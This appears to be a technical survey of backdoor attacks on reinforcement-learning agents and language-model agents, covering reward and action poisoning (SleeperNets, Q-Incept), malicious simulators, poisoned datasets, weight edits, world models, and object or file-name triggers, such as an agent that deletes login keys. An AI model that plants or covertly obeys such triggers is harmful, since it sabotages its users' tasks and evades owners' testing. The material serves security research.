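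About 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so a backdoored agent with the patch on its screen tends to miss the next ball. The agent without a backdoor plays as if the patch were not there. The counts without the patch vary greatly from one start to another (standard deviations of 364 to 549), so the differences in the last column mean little. The weak attacker did almost as much damage as the strong one, at least in this game.

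These figures are for a patch that stays on the screen until the agent fails. They don't cover a single stamped frame, which would probably have very little effect in Breakout because the agent usually has time to move back before the ball returns.

### When a fixed reward is too small

TrojDRL gives the same reward wherever the patch appears. In *SleeperNets* (2024), Rathbun, Amato and Oprea call this static reward poisoning and show that it can fail because of what happens after the triggered step.

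Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a triggered state with two actions. The target action pays +1 and ends the episode. The other action pays −1 but leads to a state worth 10. Their totals are

target action: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
other action: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The agent learns to take the other action, although the attacker has punished it every time.

A larger reward can make the target action the better choice. Suppose the attacker gives a reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other, and another action leads to 9 more in discounted future reward. The target action is then better when c > −c + 9, or c > 4.5. But the attacker has to fix c in advance, while the value of the next state varies between states and can be very large. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any fixed c and any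 poisoning rate, there is a decision process in which the target action is not the best choice in a triggered state.

Paying for the target action can also change what the agent does when no trigger is present, and so expose the attack. In their second example, an agent can reach the finish by a fast route with one state on the way or a slow route with two. Suppose that finishing pays 1, that the trigger appears in 20% of the states along the way, and that the target action pays 1 there. With γ = 0.9, the two routes are worth

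fast: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.99
slow: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 × 1 = 1.07

The agent learns to take the detour because taking it leads past more places where the attacker might reward the agent. In this example, that happens whenever γ is greater than 1 minus the poisoning rate. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, γ would have to exceed 0.99975, so the problem is serious at that rate only if c is much larger than the task's own rewards.

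### Subtracting the future

SleeperNets, the attack that gave the paper its name, avoids both failures by calculating a separate reward for each triggered step. This is dynamic reward poisoning. If the agent takes action a in a triggered state and arrives in state s′, the attacker sets the reward to

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action and 1[a = a⁺] is 1 if the agent took it and 0 otherwise. In the first example, the reward for the target action is 1 − 0 = 1, and the reward for the other action is 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. The agent still goes on to the state worth 10 after the other action, so the totals are

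target action: 1 + 0 = 1
other action: −9 + 9 = 0

The subtraction cancels later rewards, so the total is always 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action, even if the target action drives a car off the road.

This creates a new problem one step earlier. Suppose the same state is worth 9 without the trigger but only 1 with it. The agent would then learn to avoid the situations that lead there. To prevent this, the attacker adds 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2 to the reward of the preceding step. That step's return now includes 7.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.1, the same as the 0.9 × 9 it would have included without the attack.

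The attacker has to estimate V. TrojDRL changes each step while the episode is running, before its outcome is known. After the episode ends, SleeperNets adds up the discounted rewards that followed each step and edits the record before the algorithm learns from it. Rathbun and colleagues call these the inner-loop and outer-loop threat models, respectively. The outer-loop attacker needs control of the training process, for example through a compromised server, but changes only states and rewards, not the agent's actions.

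They prove two theorems about the decision process that results when the attacker knows the true values:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1 in every one of them.
- A policy is optimal in the untriggered states if and only if it is optimal there in the original, unpoisoned process.

The value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always takes that action. The correction to the preceding step leaves the value of every untriggered state unchanged. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the poisoned process therefore solves the owner's task and learns the backdoor, with no trade-off between the two.

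The theorems assume that triggered states never occur in the unmodified environment. If they did, the same state would need two different rewards, one from the attacker and one from the task. The theory therefore excludes natural events as triggers, though Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to work in practice if such states are rare during training. The theorems also assume that the trigger turns different states into different triggered states. Their guarantee applies to optimal policies, which real training only approximates, so the attack still needed testing.

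The tests compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL on six tasks. The table gives the attack success rate and the return without the trigger, which is shown as a percentage of an honest agent's return and capped at 100. Each figure is an average over three training runs with the best settings found for that attack.

| Task | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL | Return, SleeperNets | Return, TrojDRL |
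|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 100 | 57.2 | 99.0 | 91.4 |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100 | 86.7 | 96.5 | 81.3 |
| Car racing | 100 | 73.0 | 97.0 | 26.6 |
| Bitcoin trading | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.7 |
| Q*bert | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

The two attacks perform almost equally well on the Atari games, where TrojDRL first succeeded. They differ more in the driving and navigation tasks, where a wrong action has worse consequences later.

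Car racing also shows how much the subtraction matters. SleeperNets succeeded 22 to 23% of the time when Rathbun and colleagues left it out, and 97 to 100% of the time when they applied it in full. In highway merging, SleeperNets came close to 100% without the subtraction at c = 20, while TrojDRL reached 57% at c = 40. Its advantage there must come from the correction to the preceding step and the view of the finished episode.

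The attacker stamped the trigger on at most 0.5% of the states in any task. The attack could pause whenever its success rate reached 100%, so the share of stamped states fell as low as 0.0006% in the trading task.

### Rewards that have to look normal

The weakness of SleeperNets is that it relies on rewards outside the normal range, such as the −9 in the worked example. In Q\*bert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A one-line check for values outside the normal range would catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range. If the program in the worked example clips them to between 0 and 1, the −9 becomes 0, the other action totals 0 + 9 = 9, and the agent ignores the trigger again.

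Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, require the attacker to stay within the range of the task's own rewards. They prove that under this limit, neither fixed nor calculated rewards are enough in general. Forcing the agent to take the target action, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't help either, because the extra examples this gives the algorithm still show the bad outcome that really followed.

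The attacker falsifies the record of what the agent did. Suppose a car drives forward at a bend and stays on the road. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces "forward" with "turn right". The record now shows that, with the trigger in view, the car turned right and stayed on the road.

In Q-Incept, the tested version of the attack, the attacker trains its own value estimator on the agent's experience and uses it to find steps where the action was much better or much worse than usual. At a good step, the attacker adds the trigger, replaces the recorded action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far. At a bad step, it adds the trigger, keeps the recorded action and, unless that was already the target action, sets the reward to the lowest value. It also adjusts the previous step's reward as far as the limits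 allow.

In the example, the future rewards that followed the other action are now recorded as following the target action. If the highest reward is 1, the target action's total is 1 + 9 = 10 and the other action's is 9. Close counterparts of the two SleeperNets theorems hold here, again for an attacker who knows the true values.

When all attacks had to keep rewards within the normal range, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time in five of seven tasks. In Frogger, it did so with 0.3% of the steps poisoned, while TrojDRL had a success rate of 4.4% and SleeperNets 0%. In a task where the agent defended a simulated computer network, Q-Incept succeeded 93.2% of the time and the others less than 6%. When Rathbun and colleagues stopped rewriting actions but changed nothing else, Q-Incept's success rate on the network task fell below 5%.

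Highway merging was the hardest task to attack. Q-Incept succeeded 61.6% of the time and needed a poisoning rate of 10% to do so. All rewards in this task are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash also ends the episode at once, so the agent can lose a lot of future reward by taking the target action. Breakout was so easy that even TrojDRL reached 99.3% under the limits. A Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without harm, so the attacker has only a small loss of future reward to outweigh.

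Q-Incept needs more access than SleeperNets because it must be able to change stored actions as well as states and rewards. It alters only the stored data, however, so someone watching the agent play during training would see no forced moves.

### A simulator that leaves the rewards alone

All these attackers can read and change rewards, but a simulator's developer often can't, because common robotics simulators take an action and return the next state, and the user's own program calculates the reward from that state. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes Daze, an attack that works from inside such a simulator and uses the simulated robot's movement as reward and punishment.

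Occasionally, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger instead of carrying out the action, and the agent chooses again. If the agent chooses any other action, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. A robot moving at random falls over or loses time, so the user's program gives it low rewards without the attacker having to change them.

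The agent thus learns that every action except the target action lowers its return. An optimal policy in this simulator always takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that a good policy never includes random actions, which is true of most tasks people would train an agent for.

On three simulated robots with continuous actions, at a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze brought the agent within the permitted distance of the target action 92 to 99% of the time. Adapted versions of TrojDRL reached 20 to 66%, and adapted versions of SleeperNets at most 7.5%, although both could change rewards. One reason may be that an agent with continuous actions rarely takes the target action by chance. *Angel or Demon* (2026) notes this problem and reports that changing the recorded action as well can strengthen such attacks. Daze also gives the agent a partial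 signal, because the number of random steps grows with the agent's distance from the target.

Kiourti and colleagues expected agents with continuous actions to be vulnerable but did not test any. Daze confirmed this vulnerability on three simulated robots, though the trigger was artificial, an extra number attached to the state. On four Atari games, where the trigger was a visible pattern, Daze succeeded 97.6 to 99.9% of the time with 0.3% of the steps triggered.

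The same work moved two agents from simulation onto real robots with depth cameras. One was supposed to wait for another robot at an intersection, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. The other turned sharply while carrying a ball to a table, crashed and dropped the ball. These demonstrations don't give a success rate on real hardware.

### Poisoned recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without acting during training. Somebody else may have collected and published this dataset. An attacker who can publish or alter it needs no access to the environment or the training program, much like the contributor of images in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

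The attacker needs to know which actions are harmful, and the recordings may not show this. They usually come from a reasonably good policy, so even the actions with the lowest rewards may not be especially bad. Gong and colleagues solved this by training an agent on the same data to minimise its return. They then took recorded states, added a trigger, replaced the recorded action with the one this agent would choose, and gave it a high reward. The method suits recorded data particularly well because an agent that tried to do badly in a live environment would make its robot fall over at once and would never learn how to fail later in the episode.

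In one study, researchers poisoned 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, then trained agents with nine different algorithms. None of the algorithms was immune. Without the trigger, the agents' return was on average 3.4% lower than normal. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, about 5% of an episode, the average return fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task.

Some offline algorithms happen to offer a little protection. They assign low values to actions that rarely appear in the recordings because they can't test them, and this also lowers the value of a strange action that the attacker has paired with a high reward. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from the recorded action and changing it in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The resulting action is harmful but still resembles the rest of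 the data.

They also chose carefully which records to poison. A value estimator trained on the clean data gives each record a temporal-difference error:

|r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the estimated value of an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state. Records with a large gap change the estimates most during training, so Zhao and colleagues poisoned the 5% with the largest gaps.

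A simulated walking robot trained with CQL, a cautious algorithm, earned a return of 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. Gong and colleagues' method, with twice as much poisoned data, lowered the return only to 1,336. Poisoning a random 5% of the records lowered it to 2,972, so most of the drop came from choosing which records to poison. But the attack depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared. When it appeared at every twentieth step, the return was 3,166 and the robot walked almost normally.

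### Software components and finished weights

Training programs are mostly assembled from other people's code. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into the rollout buffer, which stores an agent's recent experience until the algorithm learns from it. Few users read this code. When a white pixel appears in the corner of the image, it changes observations and rewards. The attacker has to get the altered buffer into a library that the victim uses, but needs no access to the victim's own code or computers.

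The TrojanentRL attack survives complete retraining because the buffer poisons every new agent in the same way. Vyas and colleagues conclude that it defeats all defences based on retraining, but this is true only if the user retrains with the same library. Replacing the buffer and retraining from scratch would presumably produce a clean agent.

Their second attack, InfrectroRL, happens after training. The attacker downloads a published policy, edits some of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. One neuron in each layer becomes part of a switch. The attacker changes the first neuron so that it responds differently to clean and triggered inputs, then picks each later neuron from those that depend on the one before. The attacker also optimises the trigger's pixel values against the network, as Liu and colleagues did in their attack on published face-recognition networks. Liu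 and colleagues had to make substitute images and retrain several layers, but InfrectroRL needs no data or training and takes only minutes on a graphics processor.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games and found them about as effective as attacks that interfere with training directly. InfrectroRL does not tamper with training, so a clean training record is little evidence that an agent is free of its backdoor.

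### Learned world models

Some agents have a world model, which is trained to predict what their actions will do, and a separate decision module that uses these predictions to choose actions. Training a world model is expensive, which gives users a reason to download one. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier can control the agent through the world model without changing the decision module.

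The supplier first trains an agent without the backdoor and freezes its decision module. The supplier then adds a magenta sphere to some of the training scenes and adjusts the world model until its output leads the frozen module to choose the target action. If the module is a neural network, the supplier can backpropagate the error in the action through it to the world model's weights. If the module is a planner that compares many possible action sequences, the supplier trains the world model to score sequences that begin with the target action above the best-scoring sequences that begin with other actions. Another term in the loss keeps the agent's decisions in scenes without the sphere close to those of the original agent.

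The supplier needs full control of the world model's training. In the experiments, 30% of the data in the second stage came from episodes with the sphere. The share didn't need to be small because nobody else sees these data. Once the model is in use, the attacker only has to place the trigger object where the agent's camera can see it. The experiments simulated both the sphere and the camera.

Huang and colleagues attacked three kinds of agent on up to eight tasks each. They measured the root-mean-square difference between the agent's action and the target action while the sphere was visible. In the best case, the difference was 0.026, compared with 0.952 for an agent without the backdoor. Without the sphere, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the normal return.

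Controlling an agent's actions did not always make it fail the task. The sphere was visible for only about 16% of each episode, and some agents had time to recover. On two tasks in which a robot arm pushes a button, the attack lowered one agent's success rate by 90% and the planning agent's by only 6%, even though the planning agent followed the target action more closely.

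## Triggers in what the agent observes: patches, sensor readings and ordinary objects

The magenta sphere in TrojanWorld stood in the scene, where the agent's camera could see it, while someone has to draw TrojDRL's patch on the image after the game has produced it. *PNAct* lists the same two ways to activate a backdoor, modifying the environment and altering the model's input. The trigger determines which of these an attacker has to do, and therefore who could carry out the attack once the agent is in use.

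### Patches and overwritten sensor values

In a simulation, an attacker can easily add a patch, because one program produces the picture and passes it to the agent. On a real machine, the attacker would have to change the pixels between the camera and the network at the moment of the attack. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, describe this as a man-in-the-middle attack. In a later paper, Ashcraft and other colleagues call such access unrealistic for most systems.

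Many agents receive a short list of numbers instead of a picture, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. The trigger can then be a single overwritten number:

s′ⱼ = v for one chosen entry j, and s′ᵢ = sᵢ for all the others

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 backdoor designs on 11 tasks. The attacker can alter what the agent observes and edit its stored experience. Each trigger corresponds to one action, so the attacker can steer the agent step by step and change the plan without retraining the agent. In the paper's example, the attacker sends a vehicle to a supermarket instead of a hospital by activating the triggers in a different order. However, the attacker must be able to write to the sensor data throughout the journey.

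Attackers had usually picked the entry and its value by rule of thumb. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, computed them instead:

1. Let the agent train normally until its clean performance stops improving, judged by a statistical test on recent scores. When they attacked a simulated hopping robot from the start, its clean performance stayed near zero throughout training.
2. Estimate how much each entry influences the policy's output, by replacing different combinations of entries with their average values. Choose the most influential entry.
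3. Adjust v in small steps, within that entry's permitted range, to make the target action more likely.

With PPO, a common training algorithm, the attack succeeded in 86.6 to 100% of triggered states, depending on the task. It did better than TrojDRL on seven of nine tasks. The gap was largest on a simulated moon landing, where the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time and TrojDRL 34.0%. Performance without the trigger fell on some tasks, including to 79% of normal on one where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The success rates in the paper's introduction are higher than those in its results table, for example 97.1% instead of 89.9% for balancing a pendulum.

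The method also needs more access to the network than Li and colleagues assume. They assume the attacker doesn't know the network's structure, but the third step computes gradients through the network. An attacker without the weights would have to train a substitute network, as Souri and colleagues did for images.

### Triggers that the environment produces itself

A trigger value can be within its permitted range and still make the whole observation physically impossible. Simulators often describe a pendulum's angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares add up to 1. If an attacker overwrites only the cosine, each number can still be valid on its own even though no real pendulum could produce the pair.

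Ashcraft and Karra formally define an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, the set of observations the environment can produce. They call any other trigger "simple" instead of out-of-distribution. In the video game Breakout, an in-distribution trigger could be a particular combination of the ball's position, speed and direction.

Their main demonstration adds a short line of three lava squares to the lava grid described earlier. In some layouts, this line and the main river of lava form a cross or a T, which is the trigger. When the agent has seen the shape, it gets a reward only for stepping into one of the shape's lava squares. In all other layouts, it gets the usual reward for reaching the goal. After 40 million observations, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger, and walked into the shape in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

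The cross is in-distribution only because Ashcraft and Karra added the extra squares. The standard version of the task has a single line of lava, which cannot form a cross. A supplier who designs the training environment can therefore build in a suitable trigger, provided the same kind of pattern can also occur where the agent will work.

In their other example, Pursuit, four pursuers have to surround an evader that moves at random. Ashcraft and Karra first trained the pursuers normally, then retrained one of them with altered rewards. It earned a positive reward for being one step away from completing the capture and a negative reward for completing it. After about 1.2 million observations, it often got within one step of the capture without completing it.

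This trigger is part of the task, since the pursuers must pass through the almost-surrounded position to succeed. Testing the team's ordinary performance would therefore probably reveal a problem. The reported results include the retrained agent's average reward, about 250, but not the capture rates with and without the backdoor.

### Four environments

Ashcraft and colleagues later built backdoors in four environments. They trained most of the agents in ten copies of the environment at once, eight clean and two poisoned.

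In LavaWorld, a grid with one line of lava, the attacker creates an out-of-distribution trigger by adding a constant to every number in the observation, or multiplying every number by a constant, and taking the remainder after division by 256. The trigger is meant to make the agent walk into the lava. The experiments used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected.

Randomized LavaWorld places ten lava squares at random on an 11 × 11 grid. The main trigger is a cross of five adjacent lava squares, and the agent has to step into one of them. Another trigger is an arrow of three squares. The networks are of the same two types, but they first train on a smaller grid with five lava squares and no trigger.

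Colorful Memory is the earlier key-or-ball task with randomly coloured walls. The trigger is a fixed sequence of colours on nine squares at the far end, on three squares in the first room, or on both. When the trigger appears, the attacker wants the agent to choose the wrong object. The agent's network includes gated recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next.

In a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car should drive to a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks move around it. The car measures distances with LiDAR, a laser sensor. The trigger is two blocks at fixed angles to the car, each half a unit away, and is meant to make the car drive to the red circle. The experiments used fully connected networks with two or three layers of 181 or 256 neurons.

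The blocks have almost the same effect as overwriting sensor values, because they hold certain entries of the LiDAR reading nearly constant. But the attacker creates those readings by moving objects rather than altering the data.

The table gives success rates in per cent. On the triggered task, success means doing what the attacker wants.

| Environment | Backdoored, clean task | Backdoored, triggered task | Honest, triggered task |
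|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 98–99 | 98 | not given |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100 | 93 | 23–25 |
| Colorful Memory | 100 | 100 | 2–5 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 98 | 98 | 3–4 |

Honest agents scored 23–25% in Randomized LavaWorld even though they have no reason to enter lava, probably because reaching the goal counted as correct if an agent never saw the cross on its way. If backdoored agents missed the cross equally often, they entered the lava in about 69 of every 76 episodes in which they saw it, or roughly 91%.

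For the first three environments, these figures cover only agents selected because they had learned both tasks. The convergence rates are more informative because they give the share of all trained agents that reached 95% success, over a wider range of triggers and settings.

| Environment | Honest, clean task | Backdoored, clean task | Backdoored, triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415/450 (92.2%) | 419/450 (93.1%) | 242/450 (53.8%) |
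| Randomized LavaWorld | 496/496 (100%) | 622/741 (83.9%) | 99/741 (13.4%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90/180 (50.0%) | 310/360 (86.1%) | 242/360 (67.2%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240/240 (100%) | 240/240 (100%) | 239/240 (99.6%) |

A 13.4% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can train many agents and publish only one that works, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone who can only tamper with a victim's single training run.

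### Harder to learn, easier to activate?

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for a model to learn but are easier to activate. Results from the two lava environments fit the first part of this claim, since 53.8% of agents learned the out-of-distribution trigger and only 13.4% learned the in-distribution one. But the environments differ in more than the type of trigger. In Randomized LavaWorld, the agent must enter a particular group of lava squares, while in LavaWorld it can enter any lava. The layouts and training software also differ.

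Results from the other two environments suggest the opposite. Both have in-distribution triggers, and more of their agents learned the backdoor than in LavaWorld. The type of trigger is evidently not the main influence on how hard a trigger is to learn. A fair test would compare both types in the same environment with the same target behaviour.

Li and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they ran an in-distribution attack on the same nine tasks as TrojDRL. With PPO, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, slightly more often than TrojDRL. On three simulated walking and running robots, it succeeded less than 2% of the time, while TrojDRL reached 69 to 99%. The trigger may not be the reason for this gap. According to Ma and colleagues, in-distribution attacks had simply flipped the reward, and a robot with continuous actions seldom earns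 the flipped reward because it rarely performs the target action by chance. TrojDRL's strong attacker can force the robot to perform the target action.

The claim about activation is supported more by argument than by experiment. Painting a wall is clearly easier than breaking into a robot's software, but making two blocks keep pace with a moving car also takes some control. Ashcraft and colleagues doubt whether the blocks are a clear case because, although each single reading could occur naturally, two randomly wandering blocks would hardly ever follow the car for many steps. They settle the matter for their own agents by pointing out that the networks receive only one reading at a time.

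### Accidental activation and honest rewards

According to Ashcraft and colleagues, a trigger that can appear by itself may let the owner discover the backdoor during testing, but an attacker who only wants to cause damage at some point may not have to do anything after the agent is deployed.

The definition of Ω covers everything that can happen, however rarely, so it doesn't indicate how serious the problem is. A rough count for Randomized LavaWorld does. If the outer ring of the grid is wall and the start and goal are free of lava, ten lava squares fall on 79 possible places. The probability that five particular squares are all lava is

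(10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6) / (79 · 78 · 77 · 76 · 75) ≈ 0.000011

The cross fits in 49 positions, so it appears in about one layout in 1,800. An owner who tests 1,000 layouts has a 42% chance of seeing the cross at least once, and would probably take a single failure for an ordinary mistake.

The arrow has only three squares, so by the same calculation about one layout in twelve contains an arrow pointing in a given direction, if other lava nearby makes no difference. An agent wouldn't see all of these arrows, but if it obeyed every one it saw, it would fail often enough for its owner to notice.

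Accidental triggers also interfere with training, because in the clean copies of the environment they come with the honest reward. With eight clean copies and two poisoned ones, an arrow appears by chance in 0.8 × 1/12, or about 7%, of all training layouts, and the attacker places one in another 20%. About a quarter of the arrows therefore come with the honest reward. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 0.9 in a clean copy and 0 in a poisoned one, and that entering the arrow's lava pays 0 and 0.9. An agent that sees an arrow can then expect

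entering the lava: 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68
going to the goal: 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23

Obeying the trigger still yields more reward, but the advantage is half what it would be if every arrow were poisoned. If more than half of the arrows come with honest rewards, the agent does better by ignoring the arrows. Only about one in 450 crosses comes with an honest reward. The SleeperNets theorems rule out this conflict between honest and poisoned rewards by assuming that triggered states never occur naturally, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* makes the same assumption.

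A backdoor can also respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger. In Colorful Memory, the nine-square trigger has 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible colourings, so the exact one almost never appears by chance. Yet backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the walls were only similar. In four of the eight clean copies, Ashcraft and colleagues therefore changed a few squares of the trigger and kept the normal reward. This reduced the false activations, but it can't prevent those caused by exact matches. Exact matches are more common for the three-square trigger, which appears in about 0.5% of ordinary episodes because it has only 216 possible colourings.

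### A printed patch in front of a real robot

A printed patch is an intermediate case between a digital patch and a natural event. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's data, but can't control exactly how the camera captures the patch. Huang, Ye and colleagues tested this kind of trigger in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers with a camera and LiDAR.

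The robot observes a camera image and 36 distance readings. A paper patch on the floor changes the image but not the distance readings. When the robot approaches from different directions, the same patch appears with different readings, and the network may not recognise the combination as the trigger.

They therefore trained the policy on many different patches. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, generated a patch to suit each camera image. They varied the patches' size, angle and brightness, and partly covered some of them. They inserted patches only at the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these steps change the policy most. For the test, they printed one generated patch and laid it on the robot's route. It filled about 16 × 16 pixels of an 84 × 84 image.

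The table shows results on the real robot, as percentages, for policies trained with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm. BadRL is an earlier attack that also poisons only influential steps.

| Attack | PPO: goal reached, no patch | PPO: attack success | TRPO: goal reached, no patch | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | – | 93.4 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
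| BadRL | 87.3 | 57.0 | 88.2 | 46.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| Generated patches | 89.1 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 76.3 |

SleeperNets, which succeeded every time in its own simulated tests, did worst here. All the attacks used the same variations in size, angle and brightness, so those variations alone don't explain the difference. Replacing the generated patches with a single fixed one lowered the new attack's success rate with PPO from 83.5% to 43.4%. Removing the variations instead lowered it to 56.7%, and poisoning randomly chosen steps lowered it to 51.6%. Poisoning 15% of the steps rather than 5% raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time when no patch was present.

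Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed patches to the changing LiDAR readings. This is plausible, but they didn't test a robot with only a camera, so varied patches could also help by making the policy less sensitive to how the patch looks. They describe an attacker who can only insert patches into a small part of the training data, but their procedure also trains the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which requires control of the training program.

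### A knife on the counter

Ordinary objects can serve as triggers without any printing, but their appearance varies even more than a patch's. A household robot may see a knife from above, from the side or half hidden behind a bowl. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used such objects as triggers for agents built on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write out the next action. In one simulated home, the attack is meant to make the agent put a knife on the sofa whenever it sees one, whatever task the user has given it. In another, seeing a vase is meant to make the agent drop it on the floor.

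The attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it as a useful household agent. To make the poisoned examples, Zhan and colleagues let an ordinary agent work until the trigger object, a knife or a vase, came into view, and then had a simple program carry out the malicious plan. Fine-tuning on these examples together with clean ones taught the model the plan, but some agents started it when neither object was there.

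A second stage of training corrected this with pairs of images. Both images in a pair show the same scene after the same sequence of actions, one with the object and one without. The model learns to prefer the malicious action a₁ over the ordinary action a₂ when the object is there, and the reverse when it is not. For an image with the object, the main part of the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(a₁)/π₀(a₁)] − β log [π(a₂)/π₀(a₂)] )

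Here π₀ is the model after the first stage, π is the model in training, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharp the preference is. The loss falls as a₁ becomes more likely and a₂ less likely than under π₀.

The table gives the results as percentages. A false alarm is an episode in which the agent starts the malicious plan even though the object is absent.

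| Model and trigger | Clean tasks, honest | Clean tasks, both stages | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages | False alarms, first stage only | False alarms, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, knife | 17 | 18 | 47.6 | 77.9 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, vase | 32 | 34 | 40.2 | 59.2 | 22.5 | 0 |
| InternVL3 8B, knife | 19 | 23 | 46.5 | 74.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
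| InternVL3 8B, vase | 24 | 26 | 69.0 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 0 |

These agents completed the attacker's task far more often than the user's, although a successful attack took nine steps on average. Zhan and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which didn't support the second stage for images. The attack succeeded in 32.4% of episodes with the knife and 55.8% with the vase, and the false alarm rates were 10.0% and 19.5%, respectively.

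Although all the training scenes had shown the knife in normal places, it also activated the backdoor in bathrooms, gardens, garages, hallways and supermarkets, where the agent started the plan 92.3% of the time. In the vase experiment, most failures happened because the agent didn't react to a small or partly hidden object.

The false-alarm rate of zero was measured in clean test scenes that did not contain the trigger object. Most real kitchens contain knives, so an owner would soon notice the backdoor when the robot carried one to the sofa. The backdoored agents also revealed the trigger in their written reasoning, with statements such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law." Anyone who read this would be warned before the robot moved.

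### What a language-model agent reads while it works

Agents built on language models also work on computers, where they observe text such as file listings, search results and web pages. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) distinguishes triggers in the user's instruction, such as the word "sneaker", from triggers in the environment, such as a certain file in a directory. Suppose a user makes a harmless request that contains no trigger, such as finding every error message in a system log. When the agent lists the directory, the name of the trigger file appears in the result and activates the backdoor in the middle of the task. To cause this, the attacker only has to put the file where the agent will look.

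*BackdoorAgent* (2026) lists three places where a trigger can enter during a task: the agent's plan, what it retrieves from memory and what its tools return. The agent adds this text to the context for its later decisions, so the trigger can remain in its input after the step that introduced it. The attack in *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) requires several triggers to appear in order in successive observations.

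The trigger can also be an ordinary fact about the user. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers include a city such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the language of the conversation and a formal tone. The city appears in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, so it is present from the first step. One of the malicious tasks is to delete a folder of login keys and then carry on with the user's work.

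This attack relies on accidental activation, which was a risk for the attacker in the lava grid. The address range, 172.29.0.0/16, covers 65,536 addresses reserved for private networks. If an attacker knew that a company used this range internally, the backdoor could activate there without further action from the attacker, while a tester on another network would see normal behaviour.

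## Triggers spread over time, and effects that outlast them

An agent can recognise a trigger such as a knife, a lava cross or a file name from a single observation. An attacker can also exploit the agent's history, using a sequence of observations that each look ordinary as the trigger, and the agent's behaviour can stay changed after the trigger has gone.

### From one observation to a history

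The trigger function P in BadNets depends on a single input, as the standard threat model assumes. For an agent, P can depend on everything that has happened up to step t:

P(hₜ), where hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

The o's are observations and the a's are the agent's own actions. A patch is the special case in which P depends only on oₜ. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats a patch as a trigger of length 1 and calls longer triggers temporally extended.

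The agent's own actions can be part of the trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) places a backdoor's trigger in a chatbot's earlier answers, so a filter that checks only the user's messages would miss it. A sequence of triggers can also start with a common word. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, a sequence starting with "exactly" steers an agent towards one brand of product, and "exactly" worked about as well as a rare token.

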